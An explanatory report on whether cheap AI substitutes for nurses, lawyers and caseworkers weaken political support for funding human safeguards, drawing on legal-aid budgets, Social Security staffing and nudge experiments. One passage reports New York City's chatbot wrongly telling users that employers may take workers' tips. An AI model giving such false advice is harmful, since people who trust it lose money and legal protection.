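# When adequate AI substitutes weaken political pressure for stronger human safeguards

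## What would it mean for an AI substitute to weaken a human safeguard?

Clinics, courts, legal aid offices and schools now offer automated services for work that nurses, lawyers, tutors and caseworkers do. These services cost little, are available all night and reach many people no professional would have seen. But once they exist, voters and officials may see less reason to pay for professionals, an effect called crowding out. The same could happen to human safety reviewers, because AI systems increasingly check the work of other AI systems too.

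In Tampa, Florida, a tenant whose landlord will not make repairs can get a letter at midnight from Bailey B., a free AI assistant that a nonprofit law firm launched in February 2026. The firm answered 100,571 calls for legal help in 2025, and many callers did not qualify for full representation, according to Bay Area Legal Services' *Meet Bailey B., the First-of-Its-Kind AI Tool Bridging the Justice Gap* (2026). For those callers, the likely alternative to an AI-drafted letter was writing one themselves or sending none.

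A Vermont program that provides tenants with free lawyers is shutting down. *Vermont funded lawyers for tenants facing eviction* (Berlin, 2026) describes one client, Steve Koren, whose landlord went to court over $200 in allegedly unpaid rent. A Vermont Legal Aid attorney helped get the case dismissed. The program prevented 73 evictions in two years and then ran out of state money. Vermont Legal Aid had asked legislators for $745,620 more than the House had approved, partly to keep the program going (Smith, 2026, *Vermont Legal Aid FY27 Budget Request*). Legislators instead extended the program statewide and let it spend whatever remained of its original $1 million (National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel, 2026, *All about Vermont's tenant rep pilot*).

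Bailey B. covers only Florida law, so it cannot have replaced Vermont's lawyers. But if both things had happened in one state, would legislators have found it easier to refuse the lawyers because every tenant could already get a letter?

### Safeguards, substitutes and adequacy

A human safeguard is a protection or remedy that depends on a person with the skill and authority to act, such as a nurse, lawyer, tutor or safety reviewer. Authority matters as much as skill. A machine can draft a letter well, but it could not act for Koren in court, as his attorney could.

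A substitute is a cheaper automated service that does some or all of what a human safeguard does, though often only a small part. The Stanford Legal Design Lab, a university group that develops legal-help tools, estimates that a letter or simple filing takes a legal team 45 minutes to 2 hours, a motion or hearing 3 to 10 hours, and a whole case 40 to 200 hours. A tool that drafts a letter therefore replaces at most 5%, and sometimes less than 1%, of the hours of work that most people mean by having a lawyer.

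A substitute is adequate when most users or officials accept it, even if it is worse than the human safeguard in some cases. People can therefore accept bad answers from an adequate substitute. *AI and Government Workers* (2025), Samantha Shorey's report for the Roosevelt Institute, recounts that when journalists asked New York City's chatbot whether an employer could take a cut of workers' tips, it said yes, although federal law forbids this. An employer who did not know the law would have had little reason to doubt the answer.

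Officials can also disagree about similar tools. Shorey describes northern Californian cities that are trying out AI captions and translation for public meetings in almost 50 languages. A city clerk in San José emphasized that AI translation cost less than human interpreters and covered more than the three languages they had offered. San Francisco officials declined to use such tools because they make too many mistakes. By this definition, AI translation is adequate in San José but inadequate in San Francisco, whatever its error rate.

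### Four outcomes that people confuse

People arguing about automation often conflate four outcomes. A machine may take over human work (displacement). Funding for the human service may fall. Advocacy for it may fall, with fewer people campaigning, testifying or complaining. Or a court or agency may decide that the substitute satisfies a duty to provide help.

An imaginary county legal aid office with ten lawyers and a new letter-drafting tool shows how each can happen alone:

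- **Displacement.** The tool drafts all the letters, and the lawyers spend the hours they save on hearings. The budget stays the same and campaigners go on asking for more. A project in San Bernardino, California, has roughly this aim. Staff at the legal aid society there can spend hours on one letter for a disabled tenant, according to the Stanford Legal Design Lab's *A prototype report on an AI-Powered Drafting of Reasonable Accommodation Demand Letters*.
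- **Lower funding.** The county loses tax revenue and dismisses four lawyers before anyone has used the tool. Dallas came close to this. The city budgeted nearly $1 million for eviction protection in 2025, failed to deliver it, and by August 2026 was considering ending the program amid wider budget trouble, as Wood (2026) reported in *As evictions rise, Dallas may cut an advocacy program*.
- **Weaker advocacy.** Tenants who received good letters stop coming to budget hearings, but the county renews the lawyers' contract out of habit. New Orleans is in the opposite position, with money in doubt and campaigners active. Reali and Southall (2026), in *Fully fund and protect New Orleans' right to counsel*, pressed the city for $2.5 million for tenants' lawyers in its 2027 budget.
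- **A finding of sufficiency.** A judge rules that the tool meets the county's duty to inform tenants of their rights. All ten lawyers keep their jobs, and the campaign continues. The ruling may matter only years later, when the county wants to save money and no longer faces a legal obstacle.

Crowding out occurs when the existence of a substitute causes funding, advocacy or public support for a human safeguard to fall. Displacement alone is not crowding out, and neither is a court's finding that a tool suffices.

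### What a claim of crowding out must prove

Someone who alleges crowding out has to show that the substitute came first, that support or funding then fell, and that it would not have fallen anyway. Dates and budgets can establish the sequence. The last condition is harder to show because it requires comparing the actual budget with the one the same legislature would have passed that year without the tool.

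An AI substitute crowds out funding for a human safeguard when the safeguard receives less than it would have without the substitute. This can happen even while funding rises, if it would otherwise have risen further. That case is very hard to prove because public records show only what the safeguard received.

The Vermont case fails the first part of the test because none of the reported causes involves a substitute. Weiss (2026), writing to a state senator on behalf of Vermont Legal Aid, gave three causes for the group's losses in housing work. The law that authorized the tenant program was due to expire, along with $512,500 a year in funding. State funding through another agency had gone a third year without an increase for inflation, and a grant for foreclosure cases had ended.

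In other cities, it is easier to mistake the cause of cuts to tenant-lawyer programs. Many of these programs began or grew with emergency federal money during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Steward (2025), writing for the Pro Bono Institute, warned that the end of that money had left their future uncertain. Chicago launched its legal help for renters with this money and then did not keep it funded, according to City Bureau's *Fewer Resources to Prevent Evictions Leaving Chicago Renters Exposed* (2026). The federal money ran out in the same years that AI chatbots spread, so anyone who compared program budgets before and after the chatbots arrived would find cuts and could easily blame the chatbots instead of the loss of federal money.

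Timing can also mislead in the other direction. Arizona first put state money into civil legal aid in its 2026 fiscal year, a total of $3 million, when AI tools were already common. So the tools do not make new funding impossible. But the state acted while the White House was trying to abolish the federal Legal Services Corporation, which supplied between 53% and 80% of the budgets of Arizona's three legal aid groups, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2025). That threat may have outweighed any effect of chatbots on funding.

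### When the cuts come first

In the main rival explanation to crowding out, the cuts come first. Officials cut a service because money is short or they want a smaller government, and then adopt technology to soften or justify the cut. Shorey takes this view of American public administration, writing that decisions to downsize "are preceding the technological capabilities" that could replace the workers. In one of Shorey's examples, a Georgia congressman defended the firing of 1,200 workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention by saying that AI duplicated their jobs. In another, the council president of Williamsport, Pennsylvania, suggested that AI might help maintain city services as tax revenue shrank.

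Drawing on 12 years as a legal aid lawyer, De Liban (2025) argues in *Austerity Intelligence* that governments even use AI to carry out the cuts. For instance, a program may assign a disabled person fewer hours of home care than a state nurse found necessary a year earlier.

The US Social Security Administration, which pays retirement and disability benefits, shows how hard it can be to tell the two accounts apart. In August 2024 it moved its national phone line to a new platform with a chatbot that answers 74 common questions. Automation handled about 300,000 calls a month in fiscal 2024 and almost 2.9 million a month in fiscal 2025. The staff available to answer the line fell from about 4,700 to just over 4,000 by June 2025. These figures come from the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025). Part of the jump in automated calls may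 be an artifact, since for some months the agency counted automated responses instead of calls. Judging only by the dates, this looks like crowding out, because the human workforce shrank after the substitute arrived.

The agency gave a different explanation. In February 2025, the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Announces Workforce and Organization Plans* (2025) set a target of 50,000 employees, down from about 57,000, and cited White House executive orders and a "bloated workforce". Romig and O'Connor's *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage* (2026) criticized the choice to "radically cut staff first and implement improvements second". The administration also closed the office that had been expanding the agency's digital services, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Reassignment Won't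 Fix the Largest-Ever Social Security Staffing Cut*. That would be a strange step if it were dismissing people because software could do their work. In July 2025 the agency began assigning about 1,000 field-office employees a day to the phones, which would not have been necessary if the chatbot had made up for the lost staff.

Most of this favors the rival account, but it does not quite exclude crowding out. The agency's commissioner wants a "digital first" service, and Romig and O'Connor cite leaked plans to halve the number of people field offices serve in 2026. Confidence in technology may have made the cuts easier to order.

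Crowding out can also follow a staffing cut made for budget reasons, if the AI tool that softened the cut's effects then weakens the demand to rehire. The cut and the failure to reverse it can have different causes.

### The baseline problem

Whether a substitute does harm also depends on what people had before it. *Most low-income tenants have no lawyer in eviction cases* (Smith, 2026) reports that 4.3% of tenants in Massachusetts eviction cases had a lawyer in 2024, while landlords had one in 90% of cases. The San Bernardino legal aid hotline serves 9,000 to 10,000 people a year, and the Stanford Legal Design Lab reports an estimate that another 15,000 calls never reach help. Most of these people had no lawyer to begin with, so a competent AI-written letter takes nothing away from them.

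But people who have no lawyer today may still get one later. Before Detroit began its right-to-counsel program, 4% of eligible tenants who appeared in court received full representation. By 2025 the figure was 94%, BridgeDetroit reported, though the city had yet to secure money for later years. If an AI tool had satisfied Detroit's council in 2022, tenants would have had a letter from the tool but might never have gotten a lawyer.

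Suppose, for illustration, that a letter is worth 1 unit to a tenant and a lawyer is worth 10, and that without the tool a city has a 30% chance of funding lawyers for everyone. The average tenant can then expect 3 units. With the tool, each tenant is certain to get at least 1 unit, but the chance of lawyers falls to q. The expected value is then 10q + (1 − q), or 1 + 9q, which is less than 3 if q is below about 22%. A fall of about eight percentage points in the chance of lawyers would therefore cancel the whole benefit of the letters.

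Whether the tool helps tenants overall depends heavily on how likely the city was to fund lawyers without it. If that chance was only 5%, tenants could expect 0.5 units without the tool, and the letters would leave them better off even if they ended all hope of lawyers. In a city on the verge of funding lawyers, the same tool can leave tenants worse off. A researcher can't distinguish these cases by asking tenants whether they are happy with the tool, because their answers don't show whether the city would have funded lawyers without it.

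### Which evidence counts for most

Experiments give the best evidence of cause. A researcher can tell a random half of a group about an easy substitute and then ask everyone whether they support the stronger measure. Because the split is random, a difference in support between the halves can be attributed to hearing about the substitute. But expressing support in a survey is very different from voting on a budget.

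Before-and-after comparisons use actual spending and staffing, but they are prone to the timing errors seen in the pandemic funds and Social Security phone line examples. They are much better with a comparison group, such as similar cities that lost the same federal money but never adopted a tool.

Planning documents rank next. A budget memo that cuts nurses or lawyers because a tool will do their work shows that officials linked the tool to the cuts before making them. But officials can also use such a memo to give a respectable reason for a decision they had already made on other grounds, and plans often fail.

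Court reasoning is more formal and narrower. When a judge holds that a self-help tool meets a legal duty, the record contains a finding that the tool is sufficient, which later litigants can use. The opinion does not show whether any legislature then spent less.

Statements by interested parties rank last as evidence, and they are common in this field. *Housing industry leader shares concerns about right to counsel* (Drew, 2026) reported that a landlord association's president-elect in Springfield, Missouri, called a proposed right to counsel a waste of tax dollars. Legal aid groups also have budgets to defend. Even when people agree on the numbers, they can use them to support opposite conclusions. The Social Security audit put the "average speed of answer" in June 2025 at 13.3 minutes, which counts people who accept a callback as having waited zero minutes. Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait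 times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) noted that callers who stayed on hold that month waited 64.5 minutes on average. The agency announced the same audit under the headline *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025).

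## Why might a good-enough substitute reduce pressure for something better?

Social scientists developed explanations for crowding out long before chatbots, using cases as different as Nigerian railways and bottled water. Most of these explanations concern users, who may leave a service, stop worrying about it, or decide that campaigning is no longer worth the effort. Officials and professionals can also change their behavior once a substitute exists.

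### The loudest users leave first

The economist Albert Hirschman wanted to know why Nigeria's state railway stayed bad although trucks competed with it. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he distinguished between unhappy customers leaving for another provider (exit) and complaining to get the service improved (voice). Public money covered the railway's losses, so its managers could tolerate losing customers to trucks, even though economists usually expect exit to discipline a bad provider. The customers who left were also the ones who cared most about quality and would have complained hardest, so exit "fatally weakened" voice without improving the service. Hirschman thought the same happened in public schools when the most demanding parents moved their children to private schools.

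But Hirschman also argued that a complaint carries more weight if the person making it could leave, so a little choice may encourage people to speak up.

*The Three Exit, Three Voice and Loyalty Framework* (Dowding and John, 2008) tested these ideas with an online survey of more than 3,000 British residents. People "locked in" to the National Health Service, meaning those who would go private if they had more money, complained more about public services, as Hirschman would expect. But people who had gone private for schooling or health care were no less likely to vote. There was a larger gap between people who were very likely to move house, 63% of whom had voted in local elections, and those who were very unlikely to, 81% of whom had. A tenant who uses a chatbot stays in the city and keeps a vote there, so this evidence gives some reason to doubt that AI tools will stop people from speaking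 up through exit alone.

James and John (2021), in *Testing Hirschman's exit, voice, and loyalty model*, ran an experiment on the same question. They asked 1,528 UK adults to imagine that their excellent local doctors' practice had become much worse, and told them they had either no other practice to go to, one other, or four others. The number of alternatives made no detectable difference to people's willingness to complain, alone or with other patients, though James and John stress that one scenario about doctors does not refute Hirschman. Satisfaction rose by 3.3 points on a scale of 0 to 10 when the practice admitted the decline and promised to do better. An automated service that answers everyone immediately might calm people in a similar way, but the experiment did not test that.

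### People who feel protected stop asking

The sociologist Andrew Szasz argued in *Shopping Our Way to Safety* (2007) that people who buy bottled water stop defending the public water supply, even though they still have taps at home. They begin to distrust tap water, switch to bottles and stop worrying about the tap. In his account, support for spending on pipes and treatment plants then weakens, and governments do not spend the money. Szasz called isolating oneself from a danger in this way "inverted quarantine", and its effect on politics a kind of "anesthesia".

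A substitute can weaken political pressure without really protecting people. Americans paid about 1,000 times as much for bottled water as for tap water, although the rules for bottled water were looser, according to *Shopping Our Way to Safety* (2008), a UC Santa Cruz article about the book of the same name. An AI tool could also weaken pressure for stronger safeguards if its users believe it has dealt with their problem.

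*Speaking Up or Opting Out* (Teodoro, Zuhlke and Switzer, 2022) found that bottled-water drinkers in the United States take less part in politics, and that voting rates fall as consumption rises. But it also found that people who distrust government are more likely to drink bottled water, so distrust could explain both the bottled-water use and the lower turnout.

Other research points the opposite way. *Does Changing a Light Bulb Lead to Changing the World?* (Willis and Schor, 2012) cites European and Canadian studies in which people who shop according to their principles are more politically active than others. The kind of purchase may explain the difference. Someone who pays extra for a greener product is acting on a public concern, whereas bottled water protects only the person who drinks it. A letter that a chatbot writes to one landlord is more like bottled water, because it mainly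 helps the tenant who sends it.

The effect also depends on which users the alternative satisfies. Busemeyer and Iversen (2020) argue in *The Welfare State with Private Alternatives* that private alternatives undermine support for public social insurance mainly among middle- and upper-income people, whose backing such programs need. Free legal chatbots attract a different group. Affluent voters seldom use legal aid, so a chatbot cannot draw them away from it, but its availability could still lead them to believe that poor tenants already have help.

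### Campaigning stops being worth its cost

Users who are still dissatisfied may give up a campaign because they now have less to gain from winning it. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) formally models this for industrial pollution. Firms first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to organize and press for a law, which takes time and money. If the firms have cleaned up enough, consumers don't organize.

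In this model, firms keep consumers out of politics by treating them better. This resembles a strategy economists had long studied, in which a company keeps competitors out of its market by making entry unprofitable.

The same logic can apply to a human safeguard with a few symbols. Let H be what the safeguard is worth to each member of a group, and s what the substitute is worth. Let p be the chance that a campaign for the safeguard succeeds, and K what the campaign costs each member. The group campaigns only if

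p(H − s) > K.

The campaign therefore ends once s reaches H − K/p.

Suppose again that a lawyer is worth 10 units to a tenant. A tenants' group has a 50% chance of winning lawyers for everyone, at a cost of 4 units per member. With no substitute, the expected gain is 5 units per member, so the group campaigns. If tenants already have a letter-writing tool worth 1 unit, winning lawyers would add only 9 units, and the expected gain falls to 4.5, which is still enough. A tool worth 2 units, one-fifth as much as a lawyer, lowers the expected gain to 4, which no longer exceeds the cost, so the group doesn't campaign.

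The members of the group are better off. Without the tool they could expect a net gain of 1 unit, which is 5 minus the 4 they put into campaigning, and now they get 2 without campaigning. Tenants who would never have campaigned but would have shared in a victory are worse off, because they could expect 5 units and now get 2. So the people who give up a campaign may be making a sensible choice that hurts everyone who was relying on them.

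A campaign that requires less from each member is harder to stop. If it requires 2 units per member instead of 4, the tool has to be worth 6 before the group gives up.

Maxwell and colleagues also found that firms cut toxic releases more when the threat of regulation grew, which they measured by membership in conservation groups. This supports the first half of the theory, that firms respond to the threat of a law, but does not show the second, that their restraint helps prevent one. Evidence for the second half comes from survey experiments, such as those in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, where modest voluntary programs made voters, activists and officials less inclined to seek strict rules.

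In the pollution model, firms act to prevent a law. *Public and Private Welfare State Institutions* (Thomsson, 2008) gives employers a similar option in its model of why the United States has so many job-based benefits. Firms can influence whether the government adopts a benefit for everyone by providing it to their own workers. The makers of an AI tool may have no such aim. Bay Area Legal Services, which launched Bailey B., gives free legal help itself and has good reason to want more lawyers. But the motive behind the tool would not change how tenants weigh up a campaign. A government that wanted to avoid paying for lawyers would have a reason to make its tool just good enough to weaken demand for them.

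### Officials and professionals change too

An official who refuses money for lawyers normally has to accept that some tenants will get no help. Once an AI tool exists, the official can defend the refusal more easily by saying that help is available to everyone. This defense can work even if tenants dislike the tool or have never heard of it. For example, the Georgia congressman who defended the firings at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention by pointing to AI did not need any patient to agree.

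The professionals who lose work to a substitute are often the best lobbyists for the service. Vermont Legal Aid, which employed the lawyers, made the request for more money in Vermont. Such organizations know the budget calendar, keep records of what happens to clients and can send paid staff to hearings. Few tenants facing eviction can do any of this. If an organization loses half its lawyers, it has fewer people to testify and fewer who see what goes wrong in court. If the staff are unionized, their union loses dues, and a strike becomes less of a threat if software can keep part of the service going.

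*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes a related argument about states. Governments now depend on their citizens' work for tax revenue, which gives them a reason to invest in people. If AI systems produced most of that revenue, this reason would weaken, as it has in states that rely on income from natural resources. Applying the argument to nurses or lawyers is an inference. Testing it would require a record of who lobbied for a service before and after it laid off staff.

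Professionals who expect to lose their jobs may well lobby harder at first. If this mechanism is real, lobbying should drop only after the jobs have gone, perhaps years after the tool arrived.

### A worked example with 1,000 users

Suppose 1,000 people need more help than an underfunded human service can give them, and 200 of them campaign for more funding. A substitute then satisfies 600 people, including 160 of the campaigners, who all stop campaigning. The number of people with unmet needs falls by 60%, from 1,000 to 400, while the number of campaigners falls by 80%, from 200 to 40.

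After the substitute arrived, the ratio of campaigners to people in need fell from one for every five to one for every ten. The 400 people still in need may also have the hardest cases, such as a court hearing the next morning, where a letter is no help.

If the tool had satisfied campaigners at the same rate as everyone else, it would have satisfied 120 of them, and campaigning would have fallen by 60%, the same as need. Campaigning fell further because the tool satisfied campaigners at a higher rate. That is plausible, since people who can write to a city council can probably also use a chatbot to produce a good letter.

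The example also assumes that every satisfied campaigner quits, and the result depends heavily on this:

| Satisfied campaigners who quit | Campaigners left | Fall in campaigning | Fall in unmet need |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 160 | 40 | 80% | 60% |
| 120 | 80 | 60% | 60% |
| 80 | 120 | 40% | 60% |

If more than a quarter of the satisfied campaigners carry on, campaigning falls by less than need does. Some probably would, because a tenants' union member who gets a good letter still belongs to the union, and people with stronger local ties tend to take part more in politics. In Dowding and John's survey, political participation had a correlation of 0.40 with a combined score for social capital, their term for people's local networks and ties, but only 0.06 with income.

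Satisfaction can also hide bad service. If the tool gave 100 of the 600 satisfied users wrong advice and they did not notice, 500 people would still need help. Unmet need would have fallen by only 50%, while campaigning would still have fallen by 80%.

### How a substitute can increase the demand for people

Many people never ask for help because they don't know the rules or find the forms too daunting. A tool that explains the rules and fills in the forms can help them ask, and officials then see need that already existed. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) cites research finding that reports rose by 33% when Boston introduced an app for requesting city services.

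Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 cases from 11 countries in which an official or another credible source linked a surge in requests to the public's use of AI. Some German social courts, for example, largely blamed AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. In almost all the cases, people used AI to write text and then submitted it themselves. Because the researchers included only surges already attributed to AI, the collection cannot show how common such surges are or how much of each one AI caused.

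A surge in claims can be an argument for hiring more staff, but governments can also respond by charging fees, limiting the number of requests or making people apply in person. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that governments can impose these restrictions much faster than they can add capacity. Australia's government has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, citing a wave of AI-generated ones. Even a government that decides to add capacity may buy more AI instead of hiring people.

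AI can also make campaigning cheaper. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) suggests that AI agents could strengthen grassroots groups by drafting policy proposals and managing activist campaigns. In the tenants' example, this would lower K. If the campaign cost 1 unit per member instead of 4, the tool would have to be worth 8 units, almost as much as a lawyer, before the group gave up. But if officials began to ignore letters they assumed a machine had written, p would fall too, and the group would lose some of this advantage.

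A substitute can also make professionals more useful. A lawyer might spend 10 hours a week on letters and 30 on hearings. If a tool takes over the letters, the lawyer can do a third more hearing work for the same salary, which makes that salary a better use of public money. But a budget office could instead choose to get the old amount of hearing work from a quarter fewer lawyers. So the tool leads to more help only if the service, not the budget office, decides how to use the hours it saves.

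People who use a tool may become supporters of the organization that provides it. Tens of thousands of people who got help from a legal aid group's AI assistant could form a larger constituency than the few its lawyers represented. They are more likely to support the group if the tool adds to its human service than if they use the tool instead. Bergh, in *Topping Up and the Political Support for Social Insurance*, reached a comparable result in a model of public insurance against loss of income. Policymakers could sustain support for a public scheme by making it less generous and letting people buy private insurance on top of it. People who top up still have a stake in the public scheme, which they would lose if they opted out.

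Finally, a substitute can fail so publicly that people demand something better. In an example from Szasz's book, Americans briefly believed in 1961, after an alarming speech by President Kennedy, that they could survive a nuclear war in a backyard shelter. Most lost interest as they learned what such a war would do, and only a few hundred thousand families built one. Negotiations with the Soviet Union eventually did more to reduce the danger.

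However, a substitute's public failure does not always lead to protest. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of AI, Politicization, Contestation, and Trust in Science Funding* (2026) simulates an agency that replaces expert reviewers of research proposals with AI. Proposals arrive faster than the AI can handle them, so a backlog grows. Public acceptance rises briefly and then collapses, but "the public disengages rather than contests". Paying the human reviewers more does not repair the system. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, but they illustrate how people can reject a substitute without campaigning for humans to return.

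Many failures of AI tools are also hard to see. Journalists tested New York City's chatbot and exposed its bad advice about tips. Workers who lost tips because of that advice might not have known that a chatbot was involved.

### Predictions for the real cases

If these mechanisms work as described, the effect of a substitute should depend on conditions that an observer can check:

| What to check | Crowding out is more likely if | Support for human help is more likely to hold or grow if |
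|---|---|---|
| Whom the tool satisfies | It satisfies the people who complained most, and they stop | It mainly reaches people who never complained, or satisfied campaigners carry on |
| Link to the human service | People use the tool instead of the service | The tool passes hard cases to staff, and users know it |
| Failures | They are scattered and hard to notice | They are public, people can trace them to the tool, and staff are still there to take over |
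| The campaign for human help | It is expensive and unlikely to win | It is cheap or close to winning |
| Staff time saved | The budget office takes it as savings | The service keeps it for harder cases |
| New requests | Officials can deter them with fees or limits | The law requires officials to deal with each one |

The order of events should help identify the mechanism. If satisfied users are the cause, complaints and campaigning should fall before funding does. If officials are using the tool as an excuse, funding should fall while people are still campaigning, and officials should mention the tool when they turn campaigners down. If the loss of professional lobbyists is the cause, layoffs should come first, then a decline in lobbying, and only later a further cut or a failure to rehire. If campaigning was as strong as ever and nobody involved in a cut mentioned the tool until afterward,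 a shortage of money is the better explanation.

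## Do people support strong measures less when offered an easy one?

In many experiments, they do. The clearest tests come from climate policy, where support for a demanding measure often fell when researchers also offered people an easy one, though in some tests it held steady or rose. Experiments on AI have mostly measured other things, such as whom people would rather talk to and how much AI they want the state to use.

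### A green default and a carbon tax

A carbon tax makes fuel and electricity more expensive in proportion to the carbon dioxide they release. A nudge steers people's choices without forbidding anything or raising a price. For example, a government can require electricity suppliers to put households on a renewable plan unless they opt out. Some economists worried that politicians would treat nudges as a replacement for taxes. In 2017 Richard Thaler, who helped popularize nudges, pointed out that critics had offered no evidence for this. His remark prompted six experiments on about 4,400 people, according to *The Hidden Cost of Nudging* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019).

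In Study 1A, 201 online workers imagined that they were policymakers and read about both the green default and a tax of $40 per ton of carbon dioxide. Half of them could choose only between the tax and doing nothing, and 70.30% chose the tax. The other half could choose the tax, the default, both or neither, and 55.00% chose the tax, either alone or with the default. Since both halves had read about the default, the drop must have come from being able to choose it.

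The later studies varied the wording, the policy area and the participants. Studies 3A, 3B and 4 also varied the order of the questions, so some people decided on the default before the tax and others after it.

| Study | People compared | Strong measure | Support without the default, or before it | Support with the default, or after it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 201 | Carbon tax | 70.3% | 55.0% | −15.3 |
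| 1B, mild wording | 401 | Carbon tax | 71.9% | 63.4% | −8.5 |
| 1B, costs stressed | 399 | Carbon tax | 45.5% | 37.7% | −7.8 |
| 2, green default | 402 | Carbon tax | 45.0% | 26.0% | −19.0 |
| 2, retirement default | 400 | Carbon tax | 43.7% | 44.3% | +0.6 |
| 3A, climate | 409 | Carbon tax | 60.9% | 42.5% | −18.4 |
| 3A, retirement | 401 | Larger Social Security program | 59.2% | 41.0% | −18.2 |
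| 3B, policy graduates | 321 | Carbon tax | 76.3% | 59.0% | −17.2 |
| 3B, policy graduates | 320 | Larger Social Security program | 64.4% | 54.4% | −10.0 |
| 4 | 379 | Carbon tax | 69.5% | 60.4% | −9.1 |

Support fell in all nine comparisons where the default addressed the same problem as the strong measure. Four of those drops were not statistically significant on their own: both in Study 1B, the retirement result in Study 3B, and the one in Study 4. In the mildly worded version of Study 1B, which directly repeated the first experiment, the drop was only slightly more than half as large as the original.

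Study 2 tested whether people simply dislike adopting two policies at once. If they do, adding any second policy should reduce support for the tax. But adding a default that enrolled workers in a pension plan left support unchanged.

Deciding on the default first lowered support for the tax, but deciding on the tax first did not lower support for the default. In Study 3A, support for the climate default stayed at around 86%, while the default reduced support for the carbon tax and for a larger Social Security program from a majority to a minority.

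For Study 3B, the researchers invited 4,455 alumni of a public policy school to take a survey, and 641 completed it. Just over half had held a job in which they influenced policy. Among this subgroup, offering a default still significantly reduced support for the tax in both policy areas. The alumni rated the defaults as slightly more effective than the taxes. This mistaken belief cannot fully explain the drop, because the option of a default also reduced support among participants who knew that the tax would do more.

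The choices were hypothetical and had no financial or political consequences. The researchers also presented the default alongside the tax as a solution to the same problem, which gave participants strong reason to treat it as an alternative. But a voter who hears about a legal chatbot in March and votes on a budget for lawyers in November may never connect the two.

### Telling people how little the default does

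Study 4 tested two remedies on 757 people. Without either remedy, 60% of those who decided on the default first supported the tax. A second group also read that the default would cut total emissions only slightly, because most emissions come from other sources. Of them, 72% supported the tax, about the same as the 70% among people who decided on the tax first. A third group read that the government could use the revenue to lower other taxes, and 73% of that group supported the tax.

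Telling people the truth about the default did not make them reject it. Support was 82% without the information and 79% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The equivalent for an AI tool would be telling people that it can write a letter but cannot represent a tenant at a hearing. If they reacted the same way, a city could keep the tool and lose little support for lawyers.

But the evidence for this remedy is weaker than the evidence for the problem. Each group in Study 4 had fewer than 200 people, so the study could reliably detect only differences of at least about 14 percentage points. The estimated gain from disclosure was 11 points, and the true figure could plausibly be between 1 and 21. The message also told people that most emissions came from elsewhere, so besides correcting their view of the default, it may have reminded them how large the problem was.

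Research on geoengineering, the deliberate manipulation of the climate to limit the effects of warming, offers some support. *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021) cites findings that telling people geoengineering alone cannot solve climate change reduced or removed its tendency to weaken support for emissions cuts.

### Household effort and company promises

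People's own actions can also make them feel that enough is being done. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan urged its residents to save electricity. *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts* (Kubota, 2017) describes a survey of about 12,000 of these residents by the political scientist Seth Werfel. Half of them first ticked off the energy-saving steps they had taken, and they were about 13% less likely than the other half to support a higher carbon tax.

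Werfel then gave the checklist to about 200 people who had not seen it in the first survey. Support for government action fell most among those who ticked the most boxes. A list with only one very easy step had no effect, which suggests that people need to feel they have made real progress. That explanation fits less well with another result, in which people who merely ticked a box to say that recycling was important became 15% less likely to support the tax. This effect was largest among those who cared most about the environment. Werfel also tested whether feeling morally good about oneself explained the drop, but the results were inconclusive.

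*Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (Knook, Dorner and Stahlmann-Brown, 2022) describes an experiment with 1,846 owners of small rural properties in New Zealand. Some of them read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste at home. According to Landcare Research, the reading lowered their support for climate policy in agriculture, and was more likely to do so than to lower their support for biodiversity policy. As in the carbon tax studies, support fell mainly for policies that address the same problem as the easy action.

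In both the Japanese and New Zealand experiments, people thought about their own efforts. Someone who gets a letter from a chatbot has received help rather than done a good deed, so these results apply less directly to AI services than those from the carbon tax experiments.

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, tested a substitute that someone else supplies. In its experiments, companies' voluntary programs weakened demand for strict pollution rules. The experiments included activists, who are especially useful to test because they would normally campaign for the law. The conservation group Audubon helped with that part of the study.

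In the published article, the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. In the 2017 working paper, it appeared only when nearly all of them did. The experiments concerned companies and pollution, so applying them to AI is an inference, but they suggest that a free tool for every tenant in a state would weaken demand for lawyers more than a pilot in one county would, because people could more easily believe that a universal service had dealt with the problem.

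### When the easy option raises support

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space. It is cheaper and faster than cutting emissions, so many scientists fear that the public would use it as an excuse not to cut them. In *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?*, Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021) tested this on 1,571 American adults. Some read a summary of the technology, and then all voted in a hypothetical referendum on a carbon tax that would cost the average person $10 a month.

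Support for the tax was 65.5% among people who had not read about geoengineering and 68.7% among those who had, a gap small enough to be chance. After adjusting for people's backgrounds and opinions, Cherry and colleagues estimated a statistically significant gain of 3.5 points. However, people gave some of those opinions, such as how well the tax would work, after reading about geoengineering, which may have changed their answers. That makes the adjusted figure hard to interpret. The experiment is good evidence that reading about geoengineering does not cause a large drop in support, but weak evidence that it causes a rise.

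The rise also came only from people with egalitarian views, whose support went from 79.8% to 86.1%. Support among people with hierarchical views stayed at about 46%.

Cherry and colleagues suggest that geoengineering may alarm people, draw attention to climate change or offend a belief that technology should not solve the problem. A default on an electricity bill does none of these things, which may explain why the two had different effects. The experiments also differed in that participants in the green default study could adopt the easy measure in place of the tax, whereas those in the geoengineering study only read about geoengineering. Other geoengineering studies have found no effect or greater concern about the climate, but Cherry and colleagues cite one in which geoengineering reduced support for cutting emissions when researchers presented it as a major solution.

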